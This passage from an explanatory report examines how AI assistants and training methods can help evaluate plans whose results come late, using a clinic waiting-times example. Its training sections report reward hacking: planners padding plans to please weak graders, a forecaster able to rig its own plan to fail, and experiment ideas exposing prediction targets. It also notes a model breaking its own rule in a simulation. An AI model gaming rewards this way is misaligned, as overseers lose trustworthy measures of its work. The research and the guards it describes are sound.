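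The evidence for business strategy is much weaker. The article's main example is a venture capital firm whose members said the protocol saved time and led to some distinctly better investments. According to the article, "quantitative effects will take years to assess". Hiring also differs from the clinics' choice because an employer can learn which questions matter by comparing many past candidates' scores with their later work. The clinics are choosing one plan and may not know the right questions.

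Research on hiring also casts doubt on the protocol's last step. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against giving each score an explicit weight because, they write, executives dislike doing so and it leaves no room for intuition about how the criteria interact. But Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 17 studies in which people and formulas used much the same information about applicants or students. Formulas predicted job performance over 50% better than people's overall judgments did. People tend to weight the same fact differently from case to case, usually without any gain in accuracy.

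A compromise is to make the overall judgment one more score in the formula. According to *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, this gives people a greater sense of control and generally makes decisions neither better nor worse unless the judgment gets a high weight. The managers could also fix the weights before seeing any scores. In one hiring experiment in *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*, doing this removed male raters' usual preference for one gender. This is evidence that fixing the weights first reduces bias, but it doesn't show that predictions improve.

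All of this evidence comes from human judges. If a model scores five questions in one conversation, its earlier scores are part of the input for the later ones, so the managers would need to use a separate conversation for each question. Even then, one false assumption about why patients wait could affect every score.

### DeLLMa and its forecasts

*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to supply the numbers for a decision analysis. The user gives a goal, a list of options and background information. The model then lists the unknown factors that could affect the result and suggests a few possible values for each. It rates each value from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and code converts these ratings into probabilities.

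The code next draws possible futures from these probabilities and pairs each with an option. The model ranks these pairs in small batches by how well they serve the user's goal. A statistical method turns the rankings into a utility for each pair, so that pairs the model prefers more often get higher values. Finally, the code chooses the option with the highest expected utility:

U(a) = the sum of P(s) × U(s, a) over every possible future s

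where a is an option and P(s) is the probability of that future. In practice, it averages over a sample of futures, because there are too many to list.

Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on two kinds of decision. One was which fruit a Californian farmer should plant to earn the most the following year, based on a government report from September 2021. The other was which share to hold during December 2023. With GPT-4, DeLLMa chose the best fruit 73.3% of the time and the best share 64.2% of the time. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that was simply asked to choose, scored 33.3% and 35.0%.

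The fruit test's 120 decisions were far from independent. Liu and colleagues made them from every possible combination of two or more of seven fruits, and judged them all by the same year's prices and yields. The most profitable fruit appears in 63 of these combinations, so a system that picked this fruit whenever it was available would get at least 52.5% of the decisions right. Random guessing would get about 30%, which o1-preview barely beat. The correct answers dated from 2022, before the release of the GPT-4 version used, so they may also have been in its training data.

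GPT-4's forecasts added little to its accuracy. In a smaller version of the fruit test, Liu and colleagues replaced its probabilities with equal ones for every value of a factor. Accuracy fell only from 60.0% to 58.3%, a difference of two decisions. Claude 3's accuracy fell more, from 40.8% to 32.5%. The researchers conclude that DeLLMa can work well even with poor forecasts, at least with some models. But GPT-4's small drop also means that its success is weak evidence that it could forecast. The benefit may have come from making the model compare the options under specific conditions, since the simpler prompts often led it to repeat the tone of the report.

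DeLLMa also depends on the model's comparisons matching what the user wants. When the researchers compared pairs themselves, GPT-4's choices matched theirs 70.4% of the time, and they agreed with one another 77.5% of the time. But the researchers were choosing on behalf of a farmer who only wanted to earn as much as possible, while the clinics' managers have several aims to balance.

### Do models act on their own numbers?

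More recent studies have examined whether models' choices follow from the probabilities they state. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to take on contracts that would pay only if the models succeeded. Their choices were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. If that holds for plans, the assistant's estimate should worry the managers more than how it reasons from that estimate.

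*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) used a stricter test on medical diagnosis tasks. If a stated probability captures everything the model considers relevant, other details of the case shouldn't help predict the model's choice once that probability is known. The stated probabilities often failed this test, although the failures were small for the strongest models. The clinics' assistant might therefore give a probability of 50% while its recommendation depends partly on something not reflected in that number.

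In DeLLMa, code does the final calculation, but a model can also do it. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) prompts a model to estimate a probability, calculate each option's expected value and pick the option with the higher value. One worked example compares paying 50 for certain with a 20% chance of losing 300. The second option loses 60 on average, so the model should pay the 50. The arithmetic is easy, but it doesn't test whether the 20% estimate was right.

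### Where the numbers mislead

An analysis compares only the options on its list, so this one would miss text reminders even if they were worth $350,000, more than either listed option. DeLLMa has the same limit because the user supplies the options. But adding many options makes it more likely that the one with the highest estimate was overestimated.

The probabilities may also be unstable. If the assistant gives the booking system a 50% chance in one conversation and 35% in another, the recommendation changes, even though nothing has changed at the clinics. The managers could test for this by asking several times in different words. If the answers fall on both sides of 42%, the analysis hasn't settled the choice.

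Weights can be just as arbitrary. Suppose longer hours score 5 out of 10 for reducing waits and 9 for ease, while the booking system scores 8 and 4. With equal weights, longer hours win by 14 to 12. If reducing waits counts double, the booking system wins by 20 to 19. Neither set of weights is a fact about the clinics, so the managers should at least check whether other reasonable weights would change the result.

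An exact figure can also suggest that managers know more than they do. If the chance of success could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, the booking system's expected value could be anywhere from $60,000 to $540,000, and reporting only $300,000 would hide that range. Breaking a plan into more parts won't necessarily help either. Dividing start-ups' plans into stages did not improve RouteCast's rankings.

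### Mistakes that people can find

The best argument for writing down the numbers is that people can then find and correct mistakes in them. In the clinics' analysis, the most doubtful figure is the $200,000 that longer hours gain "for certain". If the unfilled cancellations that the receptionist found explain the long waits, the booking system would succeed by filling those slots, and the evening sessions may fail because the clinics already have enough appointments.

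Suppose the booking system works only if unfilled cancellations are the cause, in which case longer hours would lose $100,000. If the clinics are instead short of appointments, longer hours would gain $500,000. If the two explanations are equally likely, longer hours are still worth $200,000 on average, and the booking system still appears better by $100,000. Someone who scored the two options separately would get the same results as before.

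But the pilot is now worth much more, because a discouraging result would suggest that the clinics are short of appointments, which makes longer hours a better choice than before. A pilot that is right 80% of the time now adds $220,000 instead of $130,000, and one that is right 60% of the time adds $40,000, exactly what it costs.

Even when the analysis is written down, people may miss such a mistake. DeLLMa treats its unknown factors as independent to simplify the calculation, and a manager could read its output without asking whether two factors have the same cause. But a manager who does ask can change the figures for longer hours and recalculate in a minute, which would not be possible if the assistant had written only that the booking system "looks promising".

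## Can models be trained to judge plans whose results come late?

The clinics' analysis depends on an estimate that the booking system has a 50% chance of working. If the assistant supplies that estimate, its developer might hope to train it to make better ones. For mathematics and coding, developers often use reinforcement learning. In a widely used version called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, a grader gives each one a reward, and the method calculates

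advantage = (reward − group average) / group spread

where the spread is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two plans earn 0.8 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the spread is 0.2, so their advantages are +1 and −1.

### Why training favours quick results

This method needs thousands of rewards, which are easy to get when a program can mark each answer immediately. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used 6,872 research goals in machine learning, and its model wrote eight plans each time it was given a goal. One pass through these goals would produce about 55,000 plans to test. In Si, Hashimoto and Yang's study, people spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each research idea, and at that rate testing all the plans would take over five million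 hours.

A late result is also hard to learn from. If waits haven't fallen after nine months, the result doesn't show which of the plan's many choices was wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents and long tasks, makes the general point that a single reward at the end of a task gives less information about each step as the task gets longer.

Developers therefore have good reason to train models mainly on tasks that can be graded quickly. This training can make a model a lot better at mathematics and code without making it any better at predicting whether patients will come in the evening.

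Training a model to write better plans doesn't necessarily make it better at judging them, so it may still approve its own bad ones. Judging a plan means predicting whether it will work, and a model can improve at that even if it can't write a good plan. Developers can also use a judge's scores as rewards to train a planner, but the planner then learns from the judge's mistakes too.

### Rubrics drawn from research papers

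Instead of waiting for a plan's results, developers can reward the plan for meeting a rubric, a written list of criteria. Goel and colleagues trained a planner this way. For each published paper, one model extracted a goal the researchers had pursued and 15 criteria for a good plan, and a second model kept the best ten criteria. One goal was to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools. Its criteria included that the method run without human help and detect when to stop making changes.

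The planner was given only the goal. The grader was a frozen copy of the planner from before training, but it was also given the criteria and a sample solution, which made grading easier than planning. For each criterion, the grader checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, well justified and economical. The plan met the criterion only if the grader found no violations. A plan that met seven of the ten criteria scored 0.7, minus a penalty if it ran over 750 words.

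Goel and colleagues then asked 25 experts to compare plans from the trained and original models for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and scored its plans 7.89 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. They also rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan. But they judged the trained model's plan more feasible only 36.4% of the time, mainly because it tended to be more complicated.

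The experts expected the trained model's plan to lead to better results in 73.4% of comparisons. This is weak evidence that its plans are better, because nobody carried them out and experts' scores predicted results poorly in Si, Hashimoto and Yang's study.

A developer could draw similar criteria from case studies of other clinics. If one criterion required evidence of why patients wait, the assistant might learn to look for it. But the developer would find that criterion only if someone in a case study had asked why patients were waiting.

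### How a planner can please the grader

A planner can raise its score without planning better, which researchers call reward hacking. The simplest way is to repeat the question. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that 11.9% to 34.1% of the criteria in earlier datasets could be inferred from the question alone. They reduced this to 3.7% by writing the questions from each paper's goal and background, and the criteria mainly from its methods and experiments.

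A planner can also exploit a lenient grader. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, the grader's scores kept rising during training, but after about 120 steps, scores from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, no longer showed the same improvement. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. The researchers therefore used the planner from step 100.

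*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured this on medical and scientific questions by comparing the training grader's decisions with those of three leading models. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common error was giving full credit to answers that met only half of a criterion. If a rubric required the clinics' plan to include a staffing risk and a way to reduce it, a weak grader might accept a plan that only named the risk.

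A stronger grader can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare medical answers from before and after training with the stronger grader. When given the rubric, the judging models preferred the trained model's answers to 85.8% of the questions, but without it they preferred the original model's answers to 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that the link between the rubrics' weighting and these changes is a correlation, and they trained only one model in each setting.

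### Guards for rubrics

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that a trick that satisfied one criterion wouldn't always earn a reward. When they trained with the full rubric, a stronger judge's score for answers to new science questions peaked and then fell by 21.5 percentage points, although the training reward stayed high. When they dropped about half the criteria at each step, the score still fell by 16.4 points. Dropping criteria slowed the decline but hardly changed the model's best score, so stopping training at the right moment might have worked about as well.

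Developers usually need a better judge than the one used in training to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a method that doesn't need a better judge. They measured how much more likely the model was to write certain answers when it was given the rubric than when it wasn't. This gap stopped shrinking at roughly the point where ratings from the three leading models stopped improving. A developer could therefore use the gap to tell when training had stopped helping, but not to find faults that the rubric had missed.

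Other guards change the grading or the rubric. The graders in *OPD Before RL* (2026) sometimes gave credit to answers that merely claimed to be correct, so the researchers regraded the answers and removed credit when the grader couldn't quote supporting text. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins. A quotation from the clinics' plan, though, could show only that the assistant had made a claim about cancellations, not that the claim was true.

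### Questions that already have answers

A developer can also use real results without waiting for them, by asking about events that happened after the model's knowledge ends. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and in later runs added about 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability, for which it earned

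reward = −(p − y)²

where p is the probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This rule favours honest forecasts. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% earns −0.21 on average, while a forecast of 100% earns −0.30.

On 1,265 later questions, the average squared error fell from 0.215 before training to 0.190 for seven combined forecasts from the best model. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202. The trained model was still clearly less accurate than the betting prices at the time of each forecast, which scored 0.151. Three of the five researchers work for a company that develops forecasting models.

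Standard GRPO made the model overconfident. Suppose it makes two forecasts with squared errors of 0.01 and 0.04. Dividing by the spread gives them advantages of +1 and −1. If the errors are 0.01 and 0.81, the advantages are the same, so the method penalizes the second forecast equally whether it is slightly worse than the first or terrible. With this method, 39.3% of forecasts were either at most 10% or at least 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%.

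Removing the division reduced that share to 7.9%, but some of the model's explanations then turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Penalties for nonsense and missing explanations made both problems less common. Turtel and colleagues also showed the model each question only once, because on a second pass it had effectively learned the answers.

A planner can't change an outcome through persuasion, but it can still exploit this reward. If the clinics' assistant were rewarded for accurate forecasts about its own plans, it could get full marks by proposing a plan that was sure to fail and giving it a 0% chance of success. A developer could avoid this by training a separate forecaster, but a planner trained to raise that forecaster's estimates might learn to describe its plans more persuasively instead of improving them. A forecaster could also be rewarded for accuracy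 that doesn't come from foresight if information about the outcomes leaks to it.

The forecasts in this kind of training often cover short periods. In *AlphaBet* (2026), half of the training forecasts cover eight days or less. *FutureWorld* (2026) stores each prediction about a real event and rewards the model when the result arrives. The same system could in principle wait nine months for a result, but it would need thousands of clinic decisions to learn much about clinics. Using past decisions would avoid the wait, but the test would be fair only if the model's knowledge ended before each decision, so the model being trained would have to be at least nine months out of date.

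### Predicting which research idea works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a judge on a task somewhat closer to choosing a plan. The judge read descriptions of two research ideas and predicted which would do better on a set of standard tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs from published papers, gave it a tool for finding related work, and tested it on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

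The trained judge was right 77% of the time. Without that training, GPT-4.1 did about as well as guessing, even with the same search tool. On 45 pairs about language technology, the trained judge got 29 right, while the majority vote of five experts got 22. This is promising, but a difference of seven pairs is too small to show how large the judge's advantage is.

A judge trained on published papers could learn what winning ideas usually look like instead of why they work. Wen and colleagues tested for this by examining 289 possible shortcuts, such as favouring more specialised ideas. The judge was right 81.3% of the time on average when a shortcut pointed to the better idea and 68.5% when it pointed to the worse one. The judge may have used some of these shortcuts, but they can't explain all of its success. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas had little effect.

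The researchers also tested the judge on 33 pairs that were not available online, using ideas that people had carried out for Si's research on AI-generated ideas. The judge got 21 right, or 63.6%. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing method, so always choosing the new idea, or always choosing the existing method, might also have beaten guessing.

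In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) reached 77.1% accuracy on their own set of pairs with a much smaller model, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. When they used reinforcement learning alone to teach the model to explain its choices, it exploited the reward and left its reasoning incomplete. Showing it examples of good reasoning first largely solved this, but the version that gave reasons was right only 71.35% of the time. The clinics' managers might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy in return for reasons they could check.

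These results are good evidence that training can improve a judge when thousands of comparable cases exist. Machine learning has unusually many such cases, because researchers routinely test competing methods on the same data and publish the scores. Clinics, by contrast, rarely try two plans under the same conditions. Wen and colleagues suggest using their judge to reward a model that proposes ideas, but they didn't test whether that model would learn to exploit the judge.

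### Rewards for intermediate steps

A developer can also reward progress before the final result. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) compares the two kinds of reward on the simple task of finding a path through a network of points. An outcome reward depends on whether the whole path is valid. A process reward also penalises any step between two points that aren't connected, so the model can learn from a path that goes wrong halfway.

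According to Chen and colleagues, Lightman and others got better results in mathematics by judging each step of a solution than by judging only the final answer, but they needed 800,000 human labels for individual steps. Researchers have since tried many ways to produce such labels automatically, but a model trained on automatic labels may learn to reward steps that look plausible instead of steps that are correct. The GroundedPRM method is designed to prevent this by searching through possible next steps and checking each one.

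Anyone can see which points in the network are connected, but the clinics have no such map. A developer would therefore have to choose milestones, such as finishing the rota or signing up six nurses. Suppose a plan earns 10 points if waits fall and one point for each milestone it reaches. A plan that reaches three milestones and has a 50% chance of cutting waits would earn 8 points on average. One that reaches 12 easy milestones and has a 10% chance of cutting waits would earn 13. The planner would learn to add milestones, and a grader that checked each one carefully would still give the worse plan more points.

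### When training and testing share an assumption

Testing a trained planner may not expose this kind of mistake. Chen and colleagues point out that those who design training rewards and those who design tests both have to decide what good progress looks like halfway through a long task. If both groups assume that more milestones mean more progress, a planner that has learned to add milestones will do well in both training and testing. Chen and colleagues call this "correlated measurement bias".

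They present it as a hypothesis because they found no specific test that had inherited a mistake from a training reward. They suggest building measures of progress from different assumptions and checking whether the measures agree. Research on rubrics shows how the overlap could arise. In the *PaperGym* study, Wang and colleagues used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to write the training criteria and to score the finished plans. Goel and colleagues used human experts, who were a more independent check, though they too saw only the written plans.

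### Training on ideas that someone has tried

The most direct way to avoid these substitutes is to carry out the plans. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a model's research ideas into code, runs the experiments and rewards the model according to the results. One task was to improve the training of a small language model within 25 minutes.

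Reinforcement learning raised the average result but not the best one. The model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out, and its reasoning became shorter. This is a serious weakness in research, where one excellent idea can be worth more than many decent ones. When the researchers instead left the model unchanged and had it build on its most successful earlier ideas, it found much better solutions. On a second task, teaching a model mathematics, this method raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best result from a class of graduate students.

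Even real experiments can reward the wrong thing. During early development, some ideas changed the small model so that it could see the text it was supposed to predict. The researchers blocked this by having the model predict one token at a time in the final test. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also warns that ideas that do best in small experiments may not work at a larger scale.

These experiments took minutes or hours. None of the studies described here trained a planner, had people carry out its plans and then waited months for the results, though other researchers may have done so. Goel and colleagues' plans would be a good place to start such a study, because experts have already predicted which plan in each pair would work better.

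## How could a planning system examine early plans more thoroughly?

Several of the methods described so far can expose particular mistakes in a plan, but none can show on the first day whether the clinic managers' plan will work. A planning system (the assistant together with the people and software around it) could use these methods in sequence. The table shows one possible order.

| Step | Failure it addresses |
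|---|---|
| 1. Restate the aim | Giving a sound answer to the wrong question |
| 2. Draft several different plans before detailing any | Settling on the first workable idea |
| 3. Have reviewers judge the plans separately | Reviewers following one another, or a model favouring its own plan |
| 4. Compare whole plans | Approving sound steps that don't add up to a sound plan |
| 5. Name the assumption that matters most | Losing a serious fault among minor ones |
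| 6. Test that assumption cheaply | Rereading the same text without learning anything new |
| 7. Record forecasts and conditions for stopping | Explaining away bad results, or noticing them too late |
| 8. Reopen the choice at set dates | Keeping a plan after the reasons for it have gone |

Researchers have studied most of these parts separately, but no study seems to have tested the whole sequence. The case for it is therefore an inference, and parts that help separately may interfere with each other. Suppose four of the steps could each veto a plan, and each wrongly rejected 10% of good plans. If the mistakes were independent, only about 66% of good plans would survive all four. The managers should therefore use the reviews to inform a single decision instead of letting each reviewer veto a plan.

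### Before anyone writes a detailed plan

The managers' original question mixed an aim, shorter waits, with two ways of achieving it. The restated aim is to cut the wait for a routine appointment by a quarter within nine months, without extra overtime and for no more than $300,000. It doesn't mention opening hours or software, so it leaves room for other plans.

The assistant can draft the statement and list what is still unclear, such as whether urgent appointments count. The managers have to confirm it, because only they know what they want, and even careful readers overlook ambiguities. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), three management researchers read 15 business tasks with deliberate ambiguities. Their average accuracy in classifying the tasks and finding the ambiguities was 86.7%, although they knew what to look for.

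Next, the assistant drafts several plans of about half a page each, because short drafts are probably easier to give up than a finished rota. To make the plans differ, the managers can start a new conversation for each one and suggest a different explanation for the waits. One draft could assume a shortage of appointments, and another that cancellations go unfilled. A third could assume that many patients forget to come, which text reminders might fix. A fourth could assume that many have only a quick question, so that telephone consultations would free appointments. The list should also include "change nothing" for comparison.

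The managers could sketch plans of their own before seeing the assistant's. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,053 first-year students of economics, finance and management. According to Bocconi, the Italian university where several of the researchers work, students who used AI received higher evaluations, but students trained in causal reasoning had ideas that differed more from their peers'. Variety is useful at this stage because nobody yet knows why patients wait, though more varied ideas aren't necessarily better.

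### Separate reviews of whole plans

Each reviewer receives the restated aim and all the drafts in random order, without the assistant's recommendation. Each writes a judgment before reading anyone else's. Nine models may provide only about as much information as two independent reviews, so the managers would probably do better with two or three models from different companies, plus a nurse and a receptionist. One reviewer could run a premortem on each plan.

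The reviewers answer the same questions about every plan. The most useful question is whether the plan would achieve its aim if every step went exactly as written. A reviewer who saw only the plan for longer hours might take the shortage of appointments for granted. The reviewer is more likely to notice that assumption when comparing the plan with the booking plan, which assumes there are enough appointments.

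The reviewers then estimate what each plan would be worth. The managers will look at the highest estimate, which is probably too high even if every reviewer is unbiased.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that if people consistently choose the option with the highest estimated value, it will on average turn out worse than estimated, even when the individual estimates are unbiased. A plan can rank first because it is good or because its value was overestimated, so the estimate for the top-ranked plan is probably too high.

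The effect is largest when the options are equally good. In Smith and Winkler's example, the best-looking of three equal options seems better than it is by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. With ten equal options, the average is 1.54. The effect is smaller when the options differ, because the option that looks best is more often the one that is best, but it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation and found that, for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, not 0.22.

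Suppose the managers have ten plans whose true values vary with a standard deviation of $100,000, and the errors in the estimates vary by the same amount. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(100,000² + 100,000²), or about $141,000. The highest of ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the plan with the highest estimate looks about $218,000 better than an average plan. About half of this advantage is error, so the plan is really about $109,000 better.

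The correction moves each estimate towards the average:

corrected value = m + (estimate − m) × t² / (t² + e²)

Here m is the average value of the plans, t is the standard deviation of their true values, and e is the standard deviation of the errors. In this example, t and e are equal, so the correction halves the winner's advantage.

If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the same plan still comes first, but it may no longer be worth adopting. Suppose an average plan would lose $150,000. The top plan appears to gain $68,000 but would really lose about $41,000, so the managers should change nothing.

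The correction can also change which plan ranks first. Suppose telephone consultations look $300,000 better than average, with an error of $200,000, while the booking system looks $150,000 better, with an error of $100,000. The correction reduces these estimates to $60,000 for telephone consultations and $75,000 for the booking system.

Drafting more plans still helps, as long as they really differ. With three plans instead of ten, the managers would overestimate the winner by only about $60,000, but the winner would also be only about $60,000 better than average. If the ten plans were all variations on longer hours, with true values that varied by only $20,000, the winner would look $157,000 better than average but actually be about $6,000 better.

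People don't seem to make this allowance unprompted. In research described in The Dartmouth (2017), Daniel Feiler, Jordan Tong and Anastasia Ivantsova found that the less certain people are about their options, the more likely they are to overestimate the one they choose. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in companies that use randomised experiments to decide what to launch, where the experiments they select often overstate the benefit.

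Unlike a company that runs many experiments, the clinics can't estimate t and e from past results. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, says the main problem with the correction is where these probabilities come from. The managers could estimate e from how much the reviewers disagree, but if the reviewers share a mistake, that estimate will be too low. The correction also doesn't remove shared errors. If every reviewer overvalues every plan by $60,000, the average and every corrected value will be $60,000 too high.

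*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) describes a remedy that requires neither number. The decision-maker chooses an option using one set of estimates, then values it using a second, independent set. The managers could keep two reviewers out of the first round to provide the second set. Their estimates would not be biased towards the winner unless the two reviewers made the same mistakes as the first group.

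### One assumption, tested cheaply

The reviewers will probably raise dozens of objections. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied gave minor faults about as much weight as serious ones. To avoid this, the managers can ask how likely each assumption is to be false and how much the comparison would change if it were.

In the invented figures from the decision analysis, the booking system comes out $1,000,000 ahead of longer hours if unfilled cancellations cause the waits. If the clinics are short of appointments, longer hours come out $800,000 ahead. Evening wages 10% above budget might change the difference by $30,000. The managers should therefore find out why patients wait before they discuss wages.

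Before anyone looks at the records, they agree what the result would mean. Fewer than 50 unfilled cancellations a month would favour longer hours, and more than 150 would favour the booking system. The receptionist counts 250, well above the upper limit. Without the agreed limits, a manager who liked longer hours could easily call 250 normal for clinics of this size.

The count shows that appointments go to waste, but patients on the waiting list might not want them. Staff therefore phone 30 of these patients, and 21 say they would take a cancelled appointment at a day's notice. With so few people, the true share of willing patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 88%, and some who say yes might not come. Even so, the answers make it less likely that patients can come only in the evening.

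Suppose results like these are four times as likely if unfilled cancellations are the main cause as if the clinics are short of appointments. The chance that cancellations are the main cause then rises from 50% to 80%. At 80%, the booking system is worth $660,000 and longer hours are worth $20,000. The $40,000 pilot would no longer be worth buying, because the booking system would still be worth more than longer hours even after a discouraging pilot result.

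"Four times" is a judgment, so the managers should try another figure. If the results are only twice as likely, the booking system still leads, but a discouraging pilot would change the choice, so the pilot is worth $80,000. Cheap tests can make an expensive one unnecessary, though the managers may reasonably disagree about whether they have done so here.

### Forecasts and conditions for stopping

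The managers choose the booking system and start at one of their five sites. Before it goes live, they record what they expect and what would make them reconsider.

| When | What they measure | Forecast | Reconsider if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Cancelled appointments refilled at the first site | 50% | Under 30% |
| Month 3 | Average wait at the first site compared with the others | One week shorter | No shorter |
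| Month 6 | Staff overtime at all sites | Unchanged | Up by more than 10% |
| Month 9 | Average wait at all sites | A quarter shorter | Less than a tenth shorter |

The limits have to allow for chance. If the first site has 50 cancellations a month and the system refills half of them in the long run, the refill rate in any one month could easily be anywhere from 36% to 64%. So a rate of 45% is no cause for alarm, but one under 30% probably is.

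The written forecasts also make it harder to claim later that a disappointing result was what everyone expected.

In *As Expected?*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) tested a similar practice with AI agents in simulated homes and science laboratories. The agent planned up to five actions at once and wrote down the expected result of each, except for actions meant to gather information. After each action, the system compared the expected result with the actual one. If they didn't match, it discarded the remaining actions and the agent planned again.

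On average, this method performed about as well as planning one action at a time, while using 29% to 35% fewer tokens, weighted by price. Agents that planned in batches without checking scored 5 to 11 points lower out of 100. Replanning only when the simulator reported a failed action scored 3.7 and 5.2 points lower than comparing expectations with results in the two settings where both were tested. The clinics could likewise miss early signs of trouble if they waited for patients to complain.

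The simulators returned results immediately, but the clinics' booking system won't. Zhu and colleagues also point out that a result matching the forecast doesn't prove the strategy right or prevent irreversible errors. The clinics might refill half their cancelled appointments, as forecast, and find that waits haven't changed.

A named manager or a simple program should monitor the limits, rather than the assistant alone. In the YC-Bench simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a sensible rule and broke it on the next turn.

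### When to commit and when to reopen the choice

Stopping conditions cover only the problems that someone foresaw, so the managers also plan to reconsider the whole choice after three and six months, even if nothing has crossed a limit. Each time, a reviewer who hasn't worked on the plan receives the aim, the records and the results, but none of the earlier arguments for the booking system. The reviewer then recommends what to do next, ignoring money the clinics have already spent. This might free the managers from an early commitment, although none of the studies described here tested it.

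They also have to decide how much of the plan to fix in advance. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two simulated settings where the agent lacked some of the facts. In one, the agent looked for a coin in a nine-room building with an unknown layout, and in the other it moved objects around a house.

Cautious agents planned only as far as the facts they had observed. Bold agents guessed every missing fact, planned all the way to the goal and replanned when an action failed. Both kinds succeeded about equally often, but the bold agents usually had more failed attempts. In the coin task, the bold agents needed about 40% fewer model calls than the cautious agents when the researchers told them how likely certain rooms were to be next to each other. Without that information, the bold agents saved few calls and failed far more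 often.

Huang and colleagues recommend committing to a long plan when reliable background information exists and failures are easy to undo, and being cautious when failures are serious or irreversible. The advice is sensible, but the evidence comes from two artificial settings. The probabilities in the coin task were perfectly accurate because the researchers had calculated them from the test problems. The cautious agents never received these probabilities, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of committing from the benefit of having better information.

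Some agents also treated likely connections between rooms almost as facts. The clinics' assistant might first estimate an 80% chance that cancellations cause the waits, then write every later plan as if this were certain. Repeating the probability and its evidence at each review date would make this easier to notice.

Huang and colleagues also tried a compromise in which the agent started boldly and became cautious after a set number of failures. This often combined some of the advantages of both approaches, though not with every model. The clinics could commit to three months at the first site, roughly outline the next six, and sign nothing for the other sites until the first review.

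Reopening the choice every week would be a mistake. Waiting times go up and down by chance, and staff need time to learn a new system, so the managers might abandon a good plan during a bad fortnight.

### Choices that need less review

Eight steps are too many for most decisions. A review is worth no more than the loss it prevents, and that loss is small when the choice can be reversed. If the clinics can go back, their loss is limited to the harm done before they notice the mistake, plus the cost of switching.

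Suppose 60% of early plans are bad and a full review catches half of those. If a failed one-month trial of text reminders would lose $3,000, reviewing it beforehand would save 0.6 × 0.5 × $3,000, or $900, on average. If a failed nine-month plan for longer hours would lose $100,000, reviewing it would save an average of $30,000. A review that costs $10,000 in staff time is therefore worth doing for longer hours but not for text reminders. This estimate leaves out losses from delay and from rejecting good plans, which further weaken the case for reviewing small choices.

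The managers would learn more by trying the reminders than by discussing them. They should still write down the aim and a forecast, which takes a few minutes and lets them tell whether the trial worked.

They can also make a large choice easier to reverse. Hiring evening staff on three-month contracts, or keeping the old booking system running for a while, may cost less than another round of reviews and protects against mistakes that no reviewer would find.

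However, a choice can become harder to reverse over time. After six months, staff may have arranged their childcare around evening shifts, or the supplier may have withdrawn the old booking system. Cancelling a scheme also doesn't undo all its effects. The managers can switch off a faulty booking system in a day, but a patient whose appointment it lost may already be sicker.

### The person who approves the plan

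At the end, a manager has to approve or reject the plan, and either decision can be a mistake. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) examined how people check a model's work when it is correct and when it contains an error. GPT-5 solved short problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, and the researchers showed the solutions in six formats, some with one error inserted. Fifty people recruited in university classes then looked for errors.

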